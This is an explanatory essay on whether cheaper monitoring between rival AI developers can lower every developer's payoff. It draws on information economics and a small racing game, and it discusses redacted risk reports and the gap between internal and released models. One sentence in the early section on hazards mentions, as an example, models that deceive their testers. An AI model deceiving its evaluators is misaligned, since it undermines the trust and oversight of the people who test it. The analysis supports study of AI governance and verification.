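# Whether cheaper monitoring of rival AI developers lowers every developer's payoff, and what follows for verification

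## What do AI developers know about each other, and what counts as monitoring?

AI developers, the companies and state programs that build the most capable ("frontier") AI models, see only part of what their rivals do. Cheaper monitoring would let each developer decide what to build, and how carefully, with better knowledge of the competition. In economic theory, however, rivals who all learn more about each other also change their behavior, and this can leave every one of them worse off than if they had known less. Whether this applies to AI developers matters for proposals to open their computing and models to inspection, because a company that expects to lose from such a scheme has a reason to fight it.

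### Payoffs, equilibrium and monitoring

A developer's payoff is what an outcome is worth to that developer, counting its profit, its position against rivals and its own share of the damage if something goes badly wrong. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, write down a simple version for two firms. A firm with capability $A_i$, facing a rival with capability $A_j$, earns profit at the rate

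$$\pi_i = e^{\alpha A_i - \beta A_j}, \qquad \alpha > \beta > 0,$$

until a disaster, if one comes, ends both firms' profits for good. The firm's own progress raises its profit and the rival's progress lowers it. Because $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, both firms earn more when they advance in step. Each chooses a speed between zero (a pause) and one (a race), and the danger starts when the more advanced firm gets ahead of a safety threshold that itself rises at a fixed rate.

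An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. It need not be good for anyone, and the same situation can have several. At intermediate levels of risk, Fudenberg and Koh find one equilibrium in which both firms rush, giving up safety for speed, and another in which both keep to a careful pace. Neither firm gains by slowing down alone in the first or by rushing alone in the second. The firms and the payoffs they face are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends heavily on what each firm expects the other to do.

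Compute means the chips and processing used to train and run AI models. Monitoring is any way one developer learns about another's capability or conduct, with or without the other's consent, including reading its test scores or stealing its files. It can cost almost nothing, as with checking a public leaderboard, or a great deal, as with using a spy. Verification is narrower and means checking, under an agreed or legal procedure, whether a party keeps a rule. For example, photographing a rival's building site by satellite is monitoring, and it becomes part of verification once the two developers have agreed on a limit to what may be built there.

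### Capability, conduct and hazards

A developer can learn how capable a rival is, what the rival is currently doing, and what dangers the rival has found. These are easy to confuse because one document often contains all three, but a sensible developer would respond differently to each.

A developer that knows its rivals' capabilities knows whether it is ahead or behind in the race. If it is three months behind, it might spend more, skip tests to catch up, or conclude that it has lost and move to another market. If it is far ahead, it has room to slow down, though it may prefer to keep going and finish. Its choice depends on the payoffs, and there is no general rule that knowing its position makes a developer more careful.

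Conduct means whether a rival is currently training a larger model or has paused. A developer that is willing to pause as long as others do needs to know soon whether they have, because a rival can gain a lead with each week of undetected training. A less cooperative developer can use the same information to decide when to overtake. Capability is a poor guide to conduct because a company's public model can stay unchanged for months while the company trains the next one.

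Of the things developers learn about each other, news of a hazard is the closest to ordinary useful knowledge. If one laboratory finds that a training method produces models that deceive their testers, the finding probably holds for anyone else who uses that method, and they can act on it without guessing at the first laboratory's intentions. But such news usually reveals other things about the developer too. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests frontier models and sometimes reads companies' internal documents by agreement with them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. This is a safety finding for the public, but a rival can also read it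 as a hint of how much of Anthropic's research its models can now do.

### How developers watch each other now

AI developers can see each other's released models most clearly, because anyone with an account can question a competitor's product and score the answers. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted how many days open-weight models, which anyone may download, took to match proprietary models' earlier scores. On December 3, 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

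These estimates depend on the test. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Barry estimates that the leading open-weight model in cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, is six to seven months behind the closed frontier. An undated analysis on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of roughly four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten on those with secret questions, probably because developers can train toward a test they can see. A competitor that relies on public scores alone may therefore think a follower is closer than it is. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also conclude from METR's tests of public models that the abilities that matter for AI research and development (R&D) are getting harder to measure.

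Buildings and chips are hard to hide. Epoch AI publishes data on AI data centers and chip sales, and an outsider can roughly estimate the computing power behind a single model from a company's total chip supply. This sets an upper limit on what a developer could be training, but gives little idea of what it is doing, since the same data centers can train a new model, serve customers or sit half idle.

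Developers also learn about each other through people. Job advertisements show where a company is expanding, and staff who change employers take know-how with them. Some information leaks, and developers announce some of it themselves. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) relays OpenAI's statement that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work, and that its median researcher's model use cost more than $600 a day. A competitor could not have learned this from benchmarks. But OpenAI chose the figures and the date, and a competitor cannot check either.

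There is little public evidence about spying between AI developers. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise in which people play governments and technology companies racing toward radically transformative AI. The facilitators list the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or of algorithmic secrets among the most common events in all the games. They also describe companies that stressed safety to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. Players face no legal penalty for stealing weights, and the findings rest on what three facilitators drew from their own games, so they are decent evidence of how informed people expect such a race to go but weak evidence of how often real developers steal from each other.

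Outside evaluators are the newest channel. Before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) worked mainly from what the company supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR also had ten business days of access to the model, with the model's reasoning visible, to run a few tests of its own. It drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. Rivals can read only that text. Even so, METR had more access than is usual. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products, and that when a developer grants more access, it can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

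### Released and internal capability

Developers use their models before they sell them, so their internal capability (what their unreleased models can do) is ahead of anything a competitor can test. Raschka's figure of 93 days therefore understates the gap to the true frontier by however long the leaders hold their models back.

The fullest outside assessment of one company's internal position is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), most of the METR staff involved thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. AP (2026) left out these qualifications and reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

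The grounds for the judgment mostly remained confidential. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could at least publish a table of the important evidence that it was and was not able to discuss. Even with access, much of the redacted material had several plausible readings, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together.

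Redactions can hide how close a developer thinks it is to a threshold. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the unredacted text, as Brinsa reports, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was consistent with all this, but a competitor who had only that sentence would have placed Anthropic further below a factor of 2 than the company placed itself.

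METR's assessment also charts Anthropic's public and internal models over time, and Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, used the chart to calculate the daily gap between them. From late February to late September 2026, the internal models were on average about 5 points ahead on Anthropic's own index of general capability, or 5.4 points if the period when one public model was withdrawn is included. The chart dates each internal model from the day most employees could use it, so the real gap was wider if a smaller group had access sooner. These figures cover only one company over seven months, and they don't convert to a fixed length of time, because five points represent fewer weeks when the index climbs faster.

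A developer may benefit from a hidden lead even before release. In a post that Liberty reproduces, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, called the Astra model "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available" and said that the rise in productivity had moved some plans forward by six months. Sottiaux has a product to promote, so the six-month figure deserves some caution, but it is believable that Astra sped up the company's work. Fudenberg and Koh's extension of their model to hidden capability assumes that an internal AI model brings in profit, and creates risk, only once the firm deploys it. If unreleased models speed up the work on their successors, though, a lead can grow while nobody outside can see it. The assumption about risk also looks doubtful, since Brundage and colleagues point out that harm can arise from a model that never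 reaches an outside user.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between internal and released models to widen. Releasing a model requires building safeguards, arranging secure deployment with cloud partners, and dealing with lawyers and the press, none of which helps internal research. It may also provoke a public or government reaction that quiet internal use would not. Patel also argues that revenue from today's models is becoming small compared with what a company hopes to earn by reaching superintelligence first, and that as progress speeds up, the same delay in months means a larger difference in ability. This argument rests on incentives, which could change, for instance if a company needed the revenue from a release to pay for its next round of compute.

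Anthropic's redactions show that at least one leading developer expects to lose when its rivals learn more about it. But a company that loses by being watched can still gain from an arrangement in which it also watches the others, and whether cheaper monitoring lowers its payoff depends on the combined effect.

### Losses to developers and losses to the public

Even a clear finding that cheaper monitoring hurts every developer would not establish whether it hurts anyone else. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms lose only their future profits in a disaster, and note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they took any of society's losses into account.

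Monitoring can leave developers worse off and everybody else better off, as an invented example shows. Suppose two developers can each gain 1 by taking a shortcut in testing. If both take it, the chance of a disaster rises by one percentage point, and in a disaster each developer would lose 20 and everybody else would lose 2,000. Each developer then gains 1 and expects to lose 0.2, for a net gain of 0.8, while everybody else expects to lose 20. If monitoring leads both developers to give up the shortcut, each is 0.8 worse off and everybody else is 20 better off in expectation. Something similar can happen without any risk of disaster. A developer that sees how a rival achieved a result may copy it and cut prices, which lowers both firms' margins but benefits their customers.

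Better monitoring can also benefit developers at everyone else's expense. Two developers that see each other clearly may find it easier to keep prices high or delay useful products, and both would profit. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that a government-backed slowdown could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits. Both firms in the model also earn more when they advance together, so knowledge that encouraged them to rush ahead together could raise both payoffs, provided the disaster would harm them little compared with everyone else. As Brundage and colleagues point out, the people who would bear most of that harm have little ability to scrutinize or contest what the developers do.

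## How can free information leave the people who receive it worse off?

A basic result about decisions is that free information never makes someone who decides alone worse off on average. But it can make people worse off when others react to the information, or to the fact that someone has received it, which is how rivals could all lose by learning more.

### Deciding alone

Suppose a farmer has enough seed to plant only one of two fields. One field will flood, and each is equally likely to be the one that does. Planting the dry field earns an income of 100, and planting the flooded one earns 0. The farmer's utility (how much an income is worth to the farmer) is the square root of income, so the first 50 adds more utility than the second 50. Economists call such a person risk-averse.

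Without a forecast, the farmer's expected utility is $\tfrac12\sqrt{100}+\tfrac12\sqrt{0}=5$. A reliable forecast raises this to 10, because the farmer always sows the dry field. A forecast that is right three times in four gives 7.5, and one that is no better than a coin toss gives 5. A wrong forecast can still ruin a particular harvest, but no forecast can lower expected utility, as calculated before the forecast arrives, below 5, because the farmer is free to ignore it.

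The statistician David Blackwell turned this into a general theorem in the early 1950s. Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, set it out for a person who does not know the true state of the world, $k$, but receives a signal $s$ with probability $\pi(s\mid k)$. A second source of signals, $\pi'$, is a "garbling" of the first if someone could produce it by adding noise $Q$ to the first source's signals:

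$$\pi'(s'\mid k)=\sum_s \pi(s\mid k)\,Q(s'\mid s).$$

Blackwell proved that the first source is at least as good as the second in every possible decision exactly when the second is a garbling of the first. A garbling can't be more useful than the original, because anyone who has the clean signal can add the noise themselves. It is harder to prove that if the second source is not a garbling of the first, it is better for some decision.

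All of this assumes that nothing else changes when the farmer hears the forecast. That is true of the flood, but a trading partner or a competitor might act differently because the farmer knows.

### What a forecast is worth to a whole market

The economist Jack Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971) examines what information is worth to a community as well as to one of its members. It separates foreknowledge from discovery. Foreknowledge concerns things that everyone will eventually see, such as next year's weather, so its only advantage is knowing first. Discovery concerns facts that stay hidden until someone investigates, such as whether an alloy with a certain melting point can exist.

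In the main example, everyone has 100 units of corn today and will have either 200 units next year (a good year, with probability 0.6) or 80 units (a bad year, with probability 0.4). People can trade claims to corn in either kind of year. In units of today's corn, a good-year claim costs 0.3 and a bad-year claim costs 0.5. Since everyone is alike, nobody trades. With logarithmic utility, each person's expected utility is 9.537.

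Now suppose one person learns in secret that the year will be good. That person's 80 bad-year claims are worthless, but nobody else knows this, so the person can still sell them for 40 and use the 40 to buy 133 more good-year claims. Had the news been bad, the person would have sold good-year claims and bought bad-year ones. Secret access to the news raises this person's expected utility, calculated before the news arrives, to 10.210. Speculating on the price change that follows publication raises it further, to 10.883.

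If everyone hears the news at once, prices adjust immediately and each person ends up holding what they held before, so expected utility is still 9.537. Hirshleifer asks how much the community should pay for such a forecast, and answers "None at all!" A person who hears the news alone does profit, but entirely at the expense of those who trade at the old prices.

This is why people may spend too much on learning something before others do. Their spending uses up real resources, while most of their gain is a transfer from somebody else. Differences of opinion can increase the waste. In Hirshleifer's example, a horse race costs 100 dollars to run, but knowing which horse is fastest is worth only 5 dollars to society. An owner sure of winning 90 dollars in bets would not pay the full 100 dollars, but several owners, each equally sure of their own horse, would share the cost.

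Public information does have social value when it changes what people produce. In Hirshleifer's example, each person can give up one unit of corn today for 2.5 extra units later, but must choose in advance whether the extra corn will come in a good year or a bad year. At the original prices, everyone invests for a bad year. Even a person who secretly knows that the year will be good does so, because a claim to bad-year corn still sells for more, although it will turn out to be worthless. Everyone switches to investing for a good year only when the news is public, and the investment then produces extra corn that people can use.

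The same logic applies to discoveries. Eli Whitney spent years trying unsuccessfully to enforce his patent on the cotton gin, but he could also have tried to profit by betting on the prices of cotton and cotton land before others understood how the machine would affect them. Because inventors can profit from such bets as well as from patents, Hirshleifer rejects the presumption that markets must produce too little research, but he does not conclude that they always produce too much.

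### How a forecast destroys insurance

Public news has no value in the corn example, but it does harm when people own different things and the news arrives before they have traded. Hirshleifer notes that risk-averse people in this position would pay an informed outsider to keep quiet. Economists now call the loss the Hirshleifer effect.

Suppose the two fields now belong to different farmers with the same square-root utility. Without insurance, each farmer has an even chance of 100 or 0, and so an expected utility of 5. They can do better by agreeing that whoever gets 100 will pay the other 50. Each then receives 50 for certain, which gives a utility of $\sqrt{50}\approx 7.07$.

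Suppose a perfectly accurate forecast is published before they sign. The owner of the dry field now knows they will earn 100 and has no reason to share it, and the owner of the doomed field has nothing to offer in return, so they sign no contract. Before the forecast, each farmer therefore again has an even chance of a utility of 10 or 0, which is an expected utility of 5. Although the forecast is free and correct, it leaves both farmers worse off than the contract would have. A certain income of 25 also gives a utility of 5, so each farmer would have paid up to 25, half of the insured income, to prevent publication.

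Ignoring the forecast, the option Blackwell's argument relies on, doesn't help the owner of the field that is expected to fail, because the neighbor has heard the forecast too and won't sign the agreement.

A less reliable forecast does less damage. Suppose it is right with probability $q$, where $q$ is at least one half. The farmers can still insure each other afterwards, but at fair odds the owner of the field that looks safer will get $100q$ and the other $100(1-q)$. Expected utility before the forecast is then

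$$5\left(\sqrt{q}+\sqrt{1-q}\right),$$

which is 7.07 when the forecast is a coin toss, 6.83 when it is right three times in four, 6.32 at nine times in ten, and 5 when it is always right. Over this whole range, a better forecast is worse for both farmers.

If the farmers sign a binding contract before the forecast arrives, the forecast does no harm because it can't undo the contract. Hirshleifer considers it more reasonable to assume that people have already traded when public news arrives. In that case, the news leaves them no better or worse off if it doesn't change what anyone produces.

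Practical uses of the forecast can also outweigh the harm. If an early warning let the owner of the doomed field save a crop worth $x$, each farmer's expected utility without insurance would be $5+\tfrac12\sqrt{x}$. This exceeds the 7.07 they get with insurance once $x$ is above about 17, and both farmers would then want the forecast published even though it ended their insurance.

Hirshleifer's 1971 article is about trade under uncertainty, not spying on competitors. It assumes that everyone knows what every potential trader is willing to buy and sell, and is uncertain only about facts of nature, such as the weather. A footnote mentions theft as another way to get research results. An earlier working paper, *Notes on the Private and Social Value of Information* (1967), ends by suggesting that subsidizing industrial espionage might be good policy, since it would help spread useful knowledge.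 Using Hirshleifer to argue that AI developers lose by watching each other therefore requires extending the argument from traders who face the same natural uncertainty to rivals who respond to one another.

### From traders to rivals

Economists and control theorists took that step over the following decades, many of them starting from Blackwell's theorem. In one game studied by Basar and Ho (1974), better information for either player left both players better off, but in their model of two competing firms, it helped the firm that received it and hurt the other. In *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations*, Ponssard (1976) identified the main complication, that learning about nature may also change what competitors do.

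*On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (Kamien, Tauman and Zamir, 1990) studies an outsider, the "maven", who knows something relevant to a game that other people are playing. The maven can steer the players toward some outcomes by choosing what to tell them. The working-paper version cites Hirshleifer's article.

A card game shows that information can hurt rivals even when there is no insurance for it to destroy. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2021) takes the game from work by Bruno Bassan and colleagues. Someone draws a card that is equally likely to be red or black. The first player guesses its color aloud, and then the second player guesses. If they name the same color, each gets $2, whether or not they are right. If they name different colors, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing.

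When neither player has seen the card, the second player does best to name the opposite color from the first. That pays 6 dollars half the time, or 3 on average, while agreeing pays a certain 2. The first player also averages 3. When both have seen the card, the first player names the true color, since a wrong guess would let the second player win 6 dollars, and the second player has to agree or get nothing. Both receive 2. Seeing the card leaves them worse off because it gives each a reason to make the same guess, although they earn more in total when their guesses differ. Risk aversion plays no part in the loss, since these players care only about average winnings.

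### Secret and known information

It also matters who knows that a player is informed. The same payoffs give the following averages.

| Who has seen the card | First player's average, in dollars | Second player's average, in dollars |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neither | 3 | 3 |
| Both, and both know it | 2 | 2 |
| Only the second player | 1 | 4 |
| Only the first player, in secret | 6 | 0 |
| Only the first player, and the second knows it | 2 | 2 |

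If the first player peeks at the card in secret, the first player names the right color and the second, suspecting nothing, names the wrong one. If the second player knows about the peek, the second player does better by copying the first player's guess, and both get 2 dollars. Compared with not peeking, the first player therefore earns 3 dollars more when the peek is secret and 1 dollar less when it is known.

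The second player's suspicion can lower the first player's payoff even if no one has peeked. Let $p$ be the probability the second player assigns to the first having peeked. Suppose a first player who peeks tells the truth and one who hasn't peeked guesses at random. Naming the opposite color then pays the second player $6\times\tfrac12(1-p)=3(1-p)$ on average, which is less than the certain 2 dollars from copying when $p$ is greater than one third. In that case the second player copies and the first player gets 2 dollars with or without a peek, which is a dollar less than a first player who hasn't peeked would average without the suspicion.

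Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, argued that examples of harmful information usually compare two different games, one in which everybody knows that a player is ignorant and one in which everybody knows the player is informed. Neyman instead placed both situations inside one larger game, in which the other players may be unsure which situation they are in. In that game, a player who becomes better informed while everyone else's information stays the same cannot be worse off in equilibrium. The reason is close to Blackwell's. If nobody else changes behavior, the informed player can still do whatever an uninformed one would have done.

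Amir and Lazzati (2016), in *Endogenous information acquisition in Bayesian games with strategic complementarities*, reach a similar result for games in which each player wants to do more when the others do more, such as firms that raise prices together. Buying a better signal in secret increases the buyer's expected payoff, before subtracting the signal's cost. They note that assuming secrecy is reasonable when others cannot check the quality of a player's information and have little time to react, and that other situations need a model with open purchases.

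People may be unable to ignore information that others know they have. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a firm that sees its competitor's output before choosing its own. The competitor produces more because it expects the watching firm to cut back in response. The watching firm would do better if it could promise not to look, but nobody would believe the promise.

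For AI developers, this distinguishes spying from agreed inspection. A developer that secretly reads a rival's plans keeps its advantage as long as the rival suspects nothing. Neyman's guarantee doesn't cover an inspection scheme, because every developer knows about the scheme from the start and can adjust its behavior before inspections begin.

### When information is safe

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side wins exactly what the other loses, extra information cannot hurt the player who receives it, even if the opponent knows that player has it. Each player has a guarantee, which is the highest average payoff that a strategy can secure against anything the opponent does. A better-informed player can still use every old strategy, so the guarantee cannot fall, and in equilibrium each player receives exactly the guaranteed amount. Lehrer and Rosenberg write that more information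 in these games "can never be harmful" to the player who receives it. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel extend this result to a broad class of games in which signals and moves can vary continuously.

When two players' payoffs always add up to the same total, the opponent loses whatever the informed player gains. A public announcement that informs both players may help one at the other's expense, but it cannot leave both worse off. Cheaper monitoring can therefore lower every developer's payoff only if some outcomes are worse for all of them. The race that Fudenberg and Koh describe meets this condition, since a disaster would hurt both firms.

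Information is also safe when everyone agrees on the best outcome. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2002), in *Positive Value of Information in Games*, consider games in which, with the better information, one outcome gives every player their highest available payoff. That outcome is then an equilibrium, and no equilibrium with poorer information gives any player more. Players can still coordinate badly and fail to reach the better equilibrium.

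Bassan and colleagues also prove a converse. For any range of possible payoffs in which no single combination is best for all players, there is a game with that range in which some player prefers an equilibrium with poorer information to every equilibrium with better information. The proof doesn't show how common such games are.

In *Comparison of Information Structures*, Gossner (1996) instead asks when new information keeps every old outcome possible. Gossner calls one arrangement of information richer than another if, in every game, it supports every equilibrium that the other supports, including those in which the players coordinate through their signals. Gossner proves that this holds exactly when all the players can faithfully reconstruct the old information from the new. The farmers' forecast fails this test because signing the insurance contract was an equilibrium before publication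 but not afterwards.

Bertschinger and colleagues make the broadest claim about harmful information. They find that in almost any game, some very small change in what players can observe would give a player less information and a higher payoff, unless there are limits on which changes are possible. They also work out when one change could do this for all the players together. But real monitoring makes a particular kind of information cheaper, and their result does not show that this kind is harmful. Even within a narrow class of cases, information can help or hurt. In *The value of public information in a Cournot duopoly*, Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2003) find that public information in a market with two firms has positive value under one set of conditions and negative value under another.

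## When does cheaper monitoring lower both rivals' payoffs?

Cheaper monitoring lowers both rivals' payoffs when uncertainty about the race keeps them from rushing. Each developer gains by finding out where it stands, but if both find out, both rush whenever the race is close. The small game below shows how. Its numbers are illustrative, and changing one of them reverses the result.

### Two developers and an unknown gap

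Two developers are close in capability with probability $q$ and otherwise far apart. Neither knows which. Each can secretly pay an acquisition cost $c$ to find out, and then chooses restraint or rushing without seeing the other's choice. They play once. Before subtracting $c$, the payoffs are:

| | Close in capability | Far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 each | 6 each |
| One rushes | 9 for the rusher, 0 for the rival | 1 for the rusher, 6 for the rival |
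| Both rush | 2 each | 0 each |

A developer that knows the race is close will rush whatever it expects its rival to do, since rushing gets it 9 instead of 6 if the rival holds back and 2 instead of 0 if the rival rushes. If both know the race is close, both rush and get 2 each, although they would have got 6 each by holding back. When they are far apart, rushing doesn't change who wins and only adds expense and danger, so a developer that knows this holds back. The payoff of 6 for holding back in that case is the average of what the leader and the follower get.

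An uninformed developer has to pick one pace for both cases. If its rival holds back, rushing earns 3 more than restraint when they are close and 5 less when they are far apart. Restraint is therefore the better choice as long as

$$3q \le 5(1-q), \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q \le \tfrac58 .$$

Suppose the two cases are equally likely, so $q=\tfrac12$. Two uninformed developers then hold back and get 6 each, because either one would get only $\tfrac12(9+1)=5$ on average by rushing instead.

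### What happens as the cost falls

Now let one developer learn the gap while the other stays uninformed. The informed developer rushes when they are close and holds back when they are far apart, which earns $\tfrac12(9+6)=7.5$ before the cost. The uninformed one still does best to hold back, but now gets 0 half the time and averages 3. If both learn, they both rush when close, and each gets $\tfrac12(2+6)=4$ before the cost. A developer's payoff therefore depends on who learns as follows:

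| | Rival doesn't learn | Rival learns |
|---|---:|---:|
| Developer doesn't learn | 6 | 3 |
| Developer learns | $7.5-c$ | $4-c$ |

Learning is worth 1.5 to a developer if its rival is uninformed and 1 if its rival is informed. When $c$ is above 1.5, neither developer learns and each gets 6. When $c$ is below 1, each developer does better by learning whatever its rival does, so both learn and each gets $4-c$, which is less than 6 even when $c$ is 0.

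Between 1 and 1.5, learning pays only if the rival is unlikely to learn too. In the symmetric equilibrium, where both developers behave alike, each learns with a probability $p$ that makes the other indifferent between learning and not learning. The expected gain from learning is $1.5(1-p)+p=1.5-0.5p$, and setting this equal to $c$ gives

$$p=3-2c, \qquad \text{payoff}=6(1-p)+3p=6c-3 .$$

As the cost of monitoring falls from 1.5 to 1, the probability of learning rises from 0 to 1 and each developer's payoff falls from 6 to 3. In this range, every reduction makes both developers worse off.

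The same range has two one-sided equilibria, in which one developer always learns and the other never does. The one that learns gets $7.5-c$, which is between 6 and 6.5, and the other gets 3. Cheaper monitoring then slightly helps the developer that learns and hurts the other, and their combined payoff is below the original 12. The game doesn't determine which of these equilibria two real developers would reach.

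At $c=1$, each developer is 3 worse off than under mutual ignorance, losing 1 to the cost of the information and 2 to rushing when the race is close. As that cost falls further, each payoff rises from 3 to 4, but the loss from rushing remains. The effect of making monitoring cheaper therefore depends on the starting cost. Developers can already test each other's released models for almost nothing. If they can learn from those tests whether the race is close, making the tests cheaper would only save money. A steep fall in the cost of learning about unreleased models is more likely to change developers' behavior.

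These results are consistent with the guarantee Neyman proved for a player who alone becomes better informed. Before subtracting the cost of monitoring, a developer's own learning raises its payoff from 6 to 7.5 if the rival does not learn, and from 3 to 4 if the rival does. The loss comes from the rival's learning, which lowers the developer's payoff from 6 to 3 if the developer has not learned, and from 7.5 to 4 if it has.

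Secrecy also matters less here than in the card game. A developer's best pace depends on what it knows about the gap, and suspecting that its rival has looked does not change that pace. If a public body published the gap for free, each developer would again get a payoff of 4.

### When ignorance leads to rushing

Now suppose the developers are close with probability 0.8. If its rival holds back, an uninformed developer gets 6 by holding back and $0.8\times9+0.2\times1=7.4$ by rushing. If its rival rushes, it gets 1.2 by holding back and 1.6 by rushing. Two uninformed developers therefore both rush and get 1.6 each.

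Information now helps, because developers that learn they are far apart stop rushing. If both learn, each gets $0.8\times2+0.2\times6-c=2.8-c$. Both learn whenever $c$ is below 1, and both are better off for it. In the symmetric equilibrium, the two sets of odds compare as follows:

| Cost of learning | Close with probability 0.5: chance each learns | Payoff | Close with probability 0.8: chance each learns | Payoff |
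|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0% | 6 | 0% | 1.6 |
| 1.25 | 50% | 4.5 | 0% | 1.6 |
| 1.1 | 80% | 3.6 | 50% | 1.7 |
| 1 | 100% | 3 | 100% | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 3.5 | 100% | 2.3 |
| 0 | 100% | 4 | 100% | 2.8 |

Whether monitoring hurts therefore depends on what the developers do when they don't know how close they are to each other. Developers that would otherwise hold back stop doing so when they learn that they are close, while those that would otherwise rush stop rushing when they learn that they are far apart.

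Uninformed developers can both show restraint in equilibrium only if $q$ is at most 5/8. In that range, free information lowers each developer's payoff by $4q$, so the loss is greatest, at 2.5, when $q=5/8$. When $q$ is 3/4 or more, uninformed developers both rush, and free information raises each developer's payoff by $6(1-q)$. Between 5/8 and 3/4, uninformed developers each rush with probability $8q-5$ in the symmetric equilibrium, and the effect of free information changes from a loss to a gain at $q=17/24$, or about 0.71.

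The same reasoning works with other numbers. Let $t$ be what a developer gains by rushing alone when the two are close, $l$ what it loses by rushing alone when they are far apart, and $m$ what each loses when both rush in a close race instead of holding back. If neither knows how close they are, holding back is an equilibrium when $qt\le(1-q)l$. Free information then lowers each developer's expected payoff by $qm$, if informed developers rush when close and hold back when far apart. As with the farmers' insurance, an arrangement that is worth keeping on average breaks down once everyone knows which case they are in.

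The game also fails Bassan and colleagues' test for safe information because no outcome is best for both developers. In a close race, a developer that rushes alone gets a payoff of 9.

The effect of monitoring depends on how large the developers believe the gap between them is, whether or not they are right. Two companies that already assume a tight race are like the developers with $q=0.8$, and clear evidence that one of them was far ahead could calm both. Companies that think a tight race is unlikely have more to lose from learning the actual gap.

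If rushing is what endangers the public, information helps or harms the public and the developers together in both cases. With information, the chance that both rush rises from zero to one half at even odds and falls from 1 to 0.8 at $q=0.8$. This agreement depends on the game's payoffs. If each developer received a payoff of 7 when both rushed in a close race, learning that the race was close would benefit the developers but make the public less safe.

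Information can also raise both payoffs in a contest. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (2026) models two parties who each hold out until one concedes or disaster strikes. In the model, more accurate information makes peace more likely. It also raises expected welfare, partly because a peaceful settlement gives the prize to the party that values it more. The developers at even odds don't gain from information in this way, because they already hold back in both cases.

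### Learning because the other side learns

Each developer in the game learns below a cost of 1 because learning pays whatever the rival does. Rivals can also end up watching each other for a weaker reason, which is that each expects the other to watch. Pavan and Tirole (2022), in *Expectation Conformity in Strategic Cognition*, give a condition for this. Expectation conformity holds between "neither learns" and "both learn" if each player gains at least as much from learning when everyone expects both to learn as when everyone expects neither to:

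$$V(\text{learn};\text{both})-V(\text{don't};\text{both})\;\ge\;V(\text{learn};\text{neither})-V(\text{don't};\text{neither}).$$

$V$ is a player's best payoff before costs. The entry before the semicolon is what that player really does, and the entry after it is what everyone expects, which is also what the rival does. When the condition holds, some level of cost makes both outcomes equilibria. Tirole (2015), in *Cognitive Games and Cognitive Traps*, calls this a cognitive trap if players do better in the equilibrium with less learning.

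At even odds, the two developers fail the condition, because learning is worth $4-3=1$ when the rival learns and $7.5-6=1.5$ when it does not. Apart from knife-edge cases, there is therefore no cost of learning at which the developers could end up either both informed or both ignorant depending on their expectations. They face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each has a reason to learn even if it is sure the other won't.

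A small change to the payoffs can trap both developers in a worse equilibrium. In a close race, information lets a developer attack an ignorant rival and get 9 instead of 6, or defend against an informed rival and get 2 instead of 0. Suppose that both rushing in a close race gave each developer 4 instead of 2. Defense would then be worth more than attack, so learning would be worth 2 against an informed rival but still 1.5 against an ignorant one. For any cost $c$ between 1.5 and 2, it would be an equilibrium for neither developer to learn, which gives each 6, and also for both to learn, which gives each $5-c$, or at most 3.5.

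Developers can escape the trap if each has a believable assurance that the other isn't monitoring, because neither then wants to monitor. In the prisoner's dilemma, such an assurance makes monitoring more attractive, so an agreement not to monitor would need enforcement. Which of the two describes AI developers depends on whether information helps them more to get ahead of an unsuspecting rival or to avoid being left behind, and neither benefit has been measured well.

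Pavan and Tirole split their condition into two effects, the effect of being expected to learn and the effect of the rival's own learning. In the developers' game, only the rival's learning matters. In other games, expectations alone can lower a player's payoff, as in Tirole's example of someone selling a used car. If buyers expect the seller to have inspected the car carefully, they suspect that good cars stay off the market, so they offer less. The lower price makes selling a good car by mistake more costly, so the seller has more reason to inspect. If there are two equilibria, the seller is typically better off in the one with less inspection.

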